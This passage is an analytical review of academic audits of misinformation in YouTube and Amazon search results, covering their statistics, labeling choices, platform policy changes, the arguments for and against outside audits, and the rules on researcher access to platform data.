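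Under the default order, the South African results contained more misinformation than the American ones, with an effect size of r = 0.86. The authors call this large, but r measures how consistently two groups differ, not by how much. Each country had 30 scores, one per city per day, and every South African score was higher than every American one, which gives r its highest possible value for 60 scores. The gap was 0.05 on a scale from -1 to +1, about the effect of changing the eighth of ten results from neutral to promoting misinformation. The same searches were also repeated every day, so each country's 30 scores are not independent.

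Differences by topic were just as small. The table shows the average scores for the top ten results under all four sort orders.

| Topic | United States | South Africa | Significantly more misinformation in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapon | 0.45 | 0.44 | Neither |
| Lab-leak theory | 0.28 | 0.29 | Neither |
| Treatment of the virus | 0.16 | 0.15 | Neither |
| Population control | 0.16 | 0.17 | Neither |
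| Claims about Bill Gates | 0.01 | 0.02 | South Africa |
| Vaccine contents | -0.30 | -0.26 | South Africa |
| 5G | -0.46 | -0.42 | South Africa |
| Spread of the virus | -0.65 | -0.67 | United States |

Topic made far more difference than country. Which country's bots got more misinformation also depended on how many of the top results were counted. The American bots got more in the top 40 and top 50.

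Within the United States, Houston's results contained more misinformation than Los Angeles's. The reported p-value for the differences among the three American cities is below 0.01, but the reported test statistic (H = 6.98) corresponds to a p-value of about 0.03.

### What the 31.55 percent measures

The 31.55 percent is based on 48 queries that count equally, however rarely people search for them, so it does not mean that a third of what people saw about COVID-19 on YouTube was false. As in the Amazon audit, many of the queries are explicit requests for misinformation, such as "plandemic," "bill gates exposed" and "depopulate the world." "Local concoctions" had the maximum score of 1 under three sort orders, but that matters little to the average user if few people search for it.

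The bots also added a string of alternative terms for the pandemic to every query, which ordinary users would not do. All the queries were in English, which only about 10 percent of South Africans speak as their home language. Jung and colleagues acknowledge that their bots cannot show how much misinformation real users in either country encounter. Because every bot used the same queries, they are better suited to comparing places.

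The labeling rules also affected some of the scores. A video counted as promoting misinformation if it used a term such as "Kungflu" or "China virus" without challenging it, and both terms were among the search queries. Searching for a phrase tends to return videos that use it, so this rule must have raised the scores for the biological-weapon and lab-leak topics, which included these queries. The paper does not show by how much.

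### The lab-leak theory

Claims that remain in dispute are hard to label, as with the theory that the virus escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan. Jung and colleagues relied on a declassified report in which US intelligence agencies considered both a laboratory accident and a natural origin plausible. They gave videos about either theory a neutral score of 0. They counted a video as promoting misinformation only if it went further, for instance by claiming that China had built the virus as a weapon.

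This rule is defensible, but the paper presents the results less carefully. It lists the lab-leak theory as one of eight "misinformation topics" and describes the search results for it as "contaminated." Readers could easily conclude that the researchers had counted the theory itself as false.

The authors also tested whether this choice affected their comparison of the two countries. The effect size for the top ten results across all sort orders was 0.49. It rose to 0.57 when they left out the videos about the virus's origin and fell to 0.37 when they counted all of those videos as misinformation. South Africa had more misinformation in each case.

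Official assessments since then have not ruled the theory out. In January 2025, the CIA judged with low confidence that a research-related origin was more likely than a natural one. In June 2025, the World Health Organization said all hypotheses remained open.

### YouTube drops the rules

Both audits drew on YouTube's policies to decide what counted as misinformation, and YouTube has since withdrawn those policies. According to CBS News, it stopped removing false claims in 2023 that fraud or errors had marred the 2020 presidential election or earlier ones. In 2024, it ended its separate rules on COVID-19, which now falls under a broader policy on medical misinformation.

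In a letter dated September 23, 2025, Google told Jim Jordan, the Republican chairman of the House Judiciary Committee, that it would let creators return if YouTube had banned them under rules no longer in effect (Deseret News, 2025). YouTube began accepting requests to return on October 9, according to Bloomberg Government's *YouTubers Banned Over Covid, Election Misinfo May Soon Return* (2025).

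These changes matter most for the election audit, because its favorable result may have depended on removals as well as ranking. Of the 124 promoting videos in the hand-labeled sample, 67 were gone from YouTube by the time of the analysis. YouTube may not have removed all of them, since uploaders can also take videos down. But if such videos now stay up, only YouTube's ranking keeps them out of search results and recommendations, and the audit did not test ranking on its own.

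### From YouTube to AI companions

Juneja's newest work examines conversational AI systems. In January 2024, Juneja joined OpenAI's Red Teaming Network, a group of outside experts who test the company's models for risks, and helped assess GPT-4o that year.

Juneja is currently studying AI companions, chatbots that people use for friendship or romance, with a $174,999 grant from the US National Science Foundation (NSF). NSF's grant summary, *Exploring the Dynamics and Quality of Interactions with AI Companion Applications*, describes an audit in which language models play users with different psychological and behavioral profiles. The same grant supported *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (Juneja and Lomidze, 2026), which uses this approach.

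These simulated users are a new kind of sock puppet. A companion's replies depend on what the user says, so a fixed list of queries would not be enough to test it. A language model can keep a conversation going, but researchers still have to show that it behaves like the people it imitates.

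## The argument for outside audits, and the objections to it (2020–2026)

Juneja and co-authors wanted their audits to change what platforms do, and most of their papers end with advice to the company. In several, they argue for outside scrutiny.

### Why a platform would share the responsibility

The case for outside audits starts with how platforms rank results. Hussein and colleagues wrote in 2020 that search engines do not consider the credibility of results. Juneja and Mitra made the same point about Amazon, where relevance depends on what earlier customers bought. They wrote that nobody would worry if buying a milk chocolate brought up other brands, but Amazon treated books with false medical claims the same way. On this view, Amazon shares responsibility for a false claim that somebody else wrote, because its program chose the book to show a customer.

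Users may also trust what a platform shows them. In the survey for the election audit, 19.2 percent of participants trusted the credibility of YouTube's search results to a great extent, and 14.1 percent trusted its up-next recommendations that much. *Assessing enactment of content regulation policies* treats this trust as a problem, although about four in five participants did not trust YouTube so strongly.

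By 2020, some companies already treated health information differently from other content. Juneja and Mitra mention Google, which expected medical pages to come from reputable websites, and Pinterest, which blocked results for searches such as "anti-vax" and limited others to results from official health institutions. These examples weaken the general claim that ranking ignores truth, but they strengthen the case against Amazon because they show that a company can make an exception for health searches.

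### Published rules and actual practice

Companies often respond to criticism by publishing a policy. The election audit starts from the premise that "the formulation of policies does not equate to effective enactment." It found that YouTube's search results were largely in line with the company's policy, which shows that outsiders can check whether a company follows its own policy and that companies sometimes do.

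While labeling products on Amazon, Juneja and Mitra found many dietary supplements whose sellers claimed the products could treat or cure diseases, even though Amazon's policy on supplements prohibited such claims.

In 2018, Reddit announced that it was aligning its moderation with the Santa Clara Principles, standards that academics had proposed for openness about removing content. For *Through the Looking Glass* (2020), Juneja, Rama Subramanian and Mitra checked whether subreddits, the Reddit communities run by volunteer moderators, followed the principles. They interviewed 13 moderators and analyzed public moderation logs from 204 subreddits, covering five months and more than half a million removals. AutoModerator, a program that applies rules set by the moderators, made some of the removals.

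Subreddits often used AutoModerator to remove posts that contained words on a list or came from newcomers with too little "karma" (points earned from other users' votes). They did not notify the users, and none of the subreddits stated these practices in its rules. There was no standard process for appeals. The moderators disagreed about how open they should be, and Reddit's app and design often made openness difficult.

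Reddit made the promise, not its volunteer moderators, so whether the company broke its word depends on whether the promise covered subreddits. Either way, a user whose post disappears without notice is no better off. *The Gray Area* (2026) explains that the logs come only from subreddits that opted in by inviting a bot that republishes them. Moderators who publish their logs are probably more open than most, so the study may understate the problem.

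### Pressure from outside

Juneja and Mitra doubted that Amazon would change without sustained pressure, and they expected audits to create that pressure by publicizing the problem. Jung and colleagues hoped for the same effect on YouTube. Both papers cite the same study, Raji and Buolamwini's *Actionable Auditing* (2019), as evidence that this works.

That study followed up a 2018 audit of commercial software that predicts a person's gender from a photograph. The first audit had named IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii. All three released new versions, and their error rates for darker-skinned women fell by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not named, had error rates of 31.37 and 22.50 percent for the same group.

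The comparison with misinformation is loose. A company that sells face analysis wants it to be accurate, and so do its customers, so the audit exposed a defect that both would want fixed. But a store doesn't obviously lose anything when an anti-vaccine book sells well. In Amazon's case, the pressure documented to have had an effect came from the White House. The audit did reach Congress, though. Besides Schiff's letter, Juneja mentions an interview with staff of a House select subcommittee about COVID-19 and vaccine misinformation in online stores.

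Pressure can also lead a platform to fix only some of its problems. Juneja suspected that YouTube had dealt with the topics the press complained about and left others alone. An audit of a few dozen known queries could have the same effect, because a company can improve those results without changing anything else. Juneja and Mitra asked YouTube to act before critics forced it to, for instance by telling users which earlier videos had led to a recommendation. In the dissertation, Juneja adds that platforms should audit themselves, since even an expert may be unable to predict what a complex algorithm will show.

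### Repeated audits, in more countries

*Assessing enactment of content regulation policies* uses the 2021 re-audit to argue that outsiders must check platforms continuously. Juneja's own audits do not provide continuous checks. Each used new queries, so the best measurement of change over time comes from Tomlein and colleagues.

Jung and colleagues extend the argument to poorer countries. They cite complaints that YouTube does not fact-check or remove videos in languages other than English, and a 2024 review in which Urman, Makhortykh and Hannák found that most audits concentrate on the West. False claims can also do serious damage outside the West. In South Africa, people burned 5G towers during the pandemic because of a theory linking them to COVID-19.

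Their own results give this argument only modest support. The difference between the two countries was tiny under YouTube's default order, and the bots searched only in English, so the study did not test the complaint about other languages. The study does show why such audits are rare. Amazon's cloud service, which ran the bots, had only one location in Africa, and affordable local internet addresses were hard to find. The researchers' recommendations are also in tension, since they want YouTube's algorithm to behave consistently everywhere but its countermeasures to suit each region.

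### Beyond algorithms

*Towards Understanding, Measuring and Defending Against Algorithmically Curated Misinformation*, Juneja's dissertation proposal, described misinformation as four problems: algorithms, content moderation, fact-checking and design. The audits of YouTube and Amazon address the first two.

For the third, Juneja interviewed people at fact-checking organizations and news agencies on four continents. They described technical obstacles and a lack of reliable public information. Some said even their country's census data was out of date, according to the University of Washington's *Prerna Juneja receives this year's Graduate School Medal Award* (2023).

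The fourth led to YouCred, a tool Juneja developed with PesaCheck, the fact-checking organization that later supplied topics for the COVID-19 audit. YouCred generates YouTube search queries on subjects fact-checkers are following and gives them a page for labeling the videos. PesaCheck used it throughout a nine-month trial, on subjects including Ebola and the Kenyan elections. Juneja concludes that better fact-checking also requires changes in public institutions and policy, which implies that even a perfect ranking algorithm would solve only part of the problem.

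### When the platform takes part in the research

A company's cooperation can give researchers data and experimental control that they cannot get with bots. For *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023), Guess, Malhotra, Pan and colleagues worked with Meta, which replaced the ranked Facebook feed of consenting users with a chronological one for three months around the 2020 US election. These users' political attitudes did not measurably differ from those of users who kept the ranked feed, but they saw more content from untrustworthy sources, which suggested that Facebook's ranking reduced exposure to misinformation.

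Bagchi, Menczer, Lundquist and colleagues objected in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (2024) that Meta had changed the ranking during the experiment. Meta had introduced emergency measures around the election, and they estimated that the share of misinformation in what users saw fell by at least 24 percent. For part of its run, the experiment therefore compared the chronological feed with an unusually strict version of the ranked feed.

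Guess and colleagues defended the study in a published reply. Even if the objection is right, the experiment's comparison still holds, because both groups used Facebook over the same months, but the result is a poor guide to how the ranking normally works. Outside auditors face the same risk, because YouTube or Amazon can change its ranking while the bots are running, and the auditors may never learn of it.

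### Do algorithms or users drive exposure?

Bots click as programmed and don't choose what to watch as people do, so people's exposure to misinformation may have more to do with their own demand for it than with the algorithm.

Studies of real users support this objection. In *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels* (2023), Chen, Nyhan, Reifler and colleagues recorded the browsing of 1,181 Americans in 2020. Only 6 percent watched any video from a channel the researchers classed as extremist. Viewing was concentrated among people who already had high levels of racial or gender resentment, many of whom subscribed to the channels or arrived through links on other sites.

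Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian, Rivera-Lanas and colleagues compared users' choices with YouTube's recommendations more directly in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (2024). Their bots first watched the same videos as a real user. Some then kept copying the user, while others only followed YouTube's recommendations. On average, the bots that followed recommendations watched less partisan videos than the real users did, and the difference was greatest for heavy consumers of partisan content. When a bot switched to moderate videos, the sidebar recommendations lost their partisan slant after about 30 videos.

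Both studies measured political or extremist content, which is not necessarily false. Other evidence shows that the algorithm matters even when users' choices are held constant. In the fall of 2020, Bisbee, Brown, Lai and colleagues had real users click on recommendations according to fixed rules for *Election Fraud, YouTube, and Public Perception of the Legitimacy of President Biden* (2022). YouTube showed the participants who most doubted the election about three times as many videos about election fraud as it showed those who doubted it least. The absolute difference was small, about 8 of the roughly 400 videos recommended to each person.

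Search engines also return different results for the same query. Juneja and Mitra cite a comparison in which Google returned 10 percent fewer anti-vaccine results for "vaccines autism" than engines such as Bing and Qwant. Because the engines received the same query, users' demand cannot explain the difference.

Much of the disagreement comes from the studies' different baselines. Guess and colleagues compared Facebook's ranking with a chronological feed, and Hosseinmardi and colleagues compared YouTube's recommendations with people's own choices. Juneja's audits mostly compared test accounts with one another. This design can show that an account with one history receives more misinformation than an account with another, but not that either receives more than it would without the algorithm. When Juneja's papers describe a platform as "amplifying" misinformation, they claim more than this design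 can establish.

For searches, the objection is simply that someone who looks for anti-vaccine books may be getting what they asked for. Juneja and Mitra concede that a query such as "anti vaccine t-shirt" reveals what the user wants, and that misinformation in the results for a neutral query is much worse. The first YouTube study did not account for the stance of queries either. Juneja defends this on the grounds that real people often made these searches, which makes the queries realistic but does not answer the objection.

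The election audit handled the problem better. It reported results for neutral and suspicious queries separately and deliberately included some rarely used search terms. Conspiracy theorists can dominate the results for such terms when little else exists on the subject, so a curious user may find mostly false claims without looking for them.

### Lawful and disputed speech

Demoting claims judged false can suppress speech that is lawful and occasionally true. Juneja names Watergate as a conspiracy theory that proved correct, and acknowledges that new information may change which theories count as false. Relying on expert consensus works well for judging the claim that vaccines cause autism, but is riskier for questions that are still open. Facebook began removing claims that the COVID-19 virus was man-made in February 2021, then stopped in May as the debate over the virus's origin revived.

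A ranking that favors debunking videos may also favor one side's media. In the election audit, CNN appeared in the results for 62 percent of search queries on average. MSNBC and CNN supplied the most videos debunking election misinformation, while Fox News supplied the most videos promoting it. *Assessing enactment of content regulation policies* calls CNN's prominence encouraging because of the channel's debunking videos. A conservative could read the same figure as evidence of political bias. The labels that mark videos as debunking or promoting are a weak defense against that charge, since left-leaning annotators assigned them.

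The proposed remedies range from censoring videos to explaining why they were recommended, which would not restrict any content. Juneja and Mitra proposed in 2020 that misinformation on the most harmful topics be "filtered, fact-checked, and accordingly censored from the platform." In the dissertation, Juneja repeats the proposal but doubts that censorship would be enough, and also wants YouTube to recommend debunking videos to people who watch videos promoting misinformation.

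American law leaves most of these choices to the companies. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court indicated that the First Amendment protects a platform's decisions about which posts to include in a feed and how to order them. Pressure from officials, as in the Amazon emails, raises a separate constitutional question. An audit by university researchers does not compel anyone. Researchers could also use the same methods to show that a platform was burying accurate information, though Juneja's audits did not test for that.

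### What outsiders are allowed to see

Bots often break a platform's terms of service. YouTube's terms prohibit most automated access without permission, and Jung and colleagues took steps to hide that their bots were automated. Auditors work this way because a company that knows about a test can prepare for it, and Juneja and Mitra used bots partly to avoid filling real customers' recommendations with misinformation.

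In the United States, breaking a website's terms of service for research is probably not a crime. Christian Sandvig, who helped define the methods of algorithm auditing, and other researchers challenged the federal computer fraud law. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), a federal court in Washington concluded that the law did not make it a crime to violate a website's terms by creating fake accounts for their study. Companies can still close accounts or sue for breach of contract. In August 2021, Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political advertising through a browser extension installed by volunteers, much like the one in the election audit.

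Companies have also closed official sources of data. Twitter ended free access to its programming interface in 2023. The same year, YouTube removed a function that let researchers request a list of videos related to a given video. In August 2024, Meta shut down CrowdTangle, a tool for tracking how posts spread on Facebook and Instagram. Its replacement, the Meta Content Library, is open only to approved researchers.

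The European Union has moved in the other direction. Article 40 of its Digital Services Act covers platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, including YouTube and Amazon's store, and gives researchers two routes to data:

- Qualifying researchers can get access to data that is already public on the platform.
- Researchers whom a national regulator has vetted can also request internal data. The detailed rules for this took effect on October 29, 2025.

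In both cases, the research must concern systemic risks in the EU, so a study of only American election videos would not qualify. In December 2025, the European Commission fined X, formerly Twitter, €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. The Commission objected that X's terms barred eligible researchers from collecting such data independently, including by scraping. Platforms can therefore no longer rely on their terms of service alone to refuse auditors access to public data in Europe.

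Congress has considered a similar right of access. The Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, introduced in the Senate in December 2022 and again in June 2023, did not pass either time. Federal support for the field has also shrunk. In April 2025, NSF announced that it would not fund research on combating misinformation if the research could be used to infringe Americans' free speech, and it canceled many existing grants.

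Even full access to ranking data would not cover answers that a language model writes in place of a list of results. Such an answer has no ranks to weight, so auditors have to label each of its claims. They also have to ask each question repeatedly, because the answer's wording can change every time. They can still score the linked sources as a list, but those sources may not support the answer's claims.
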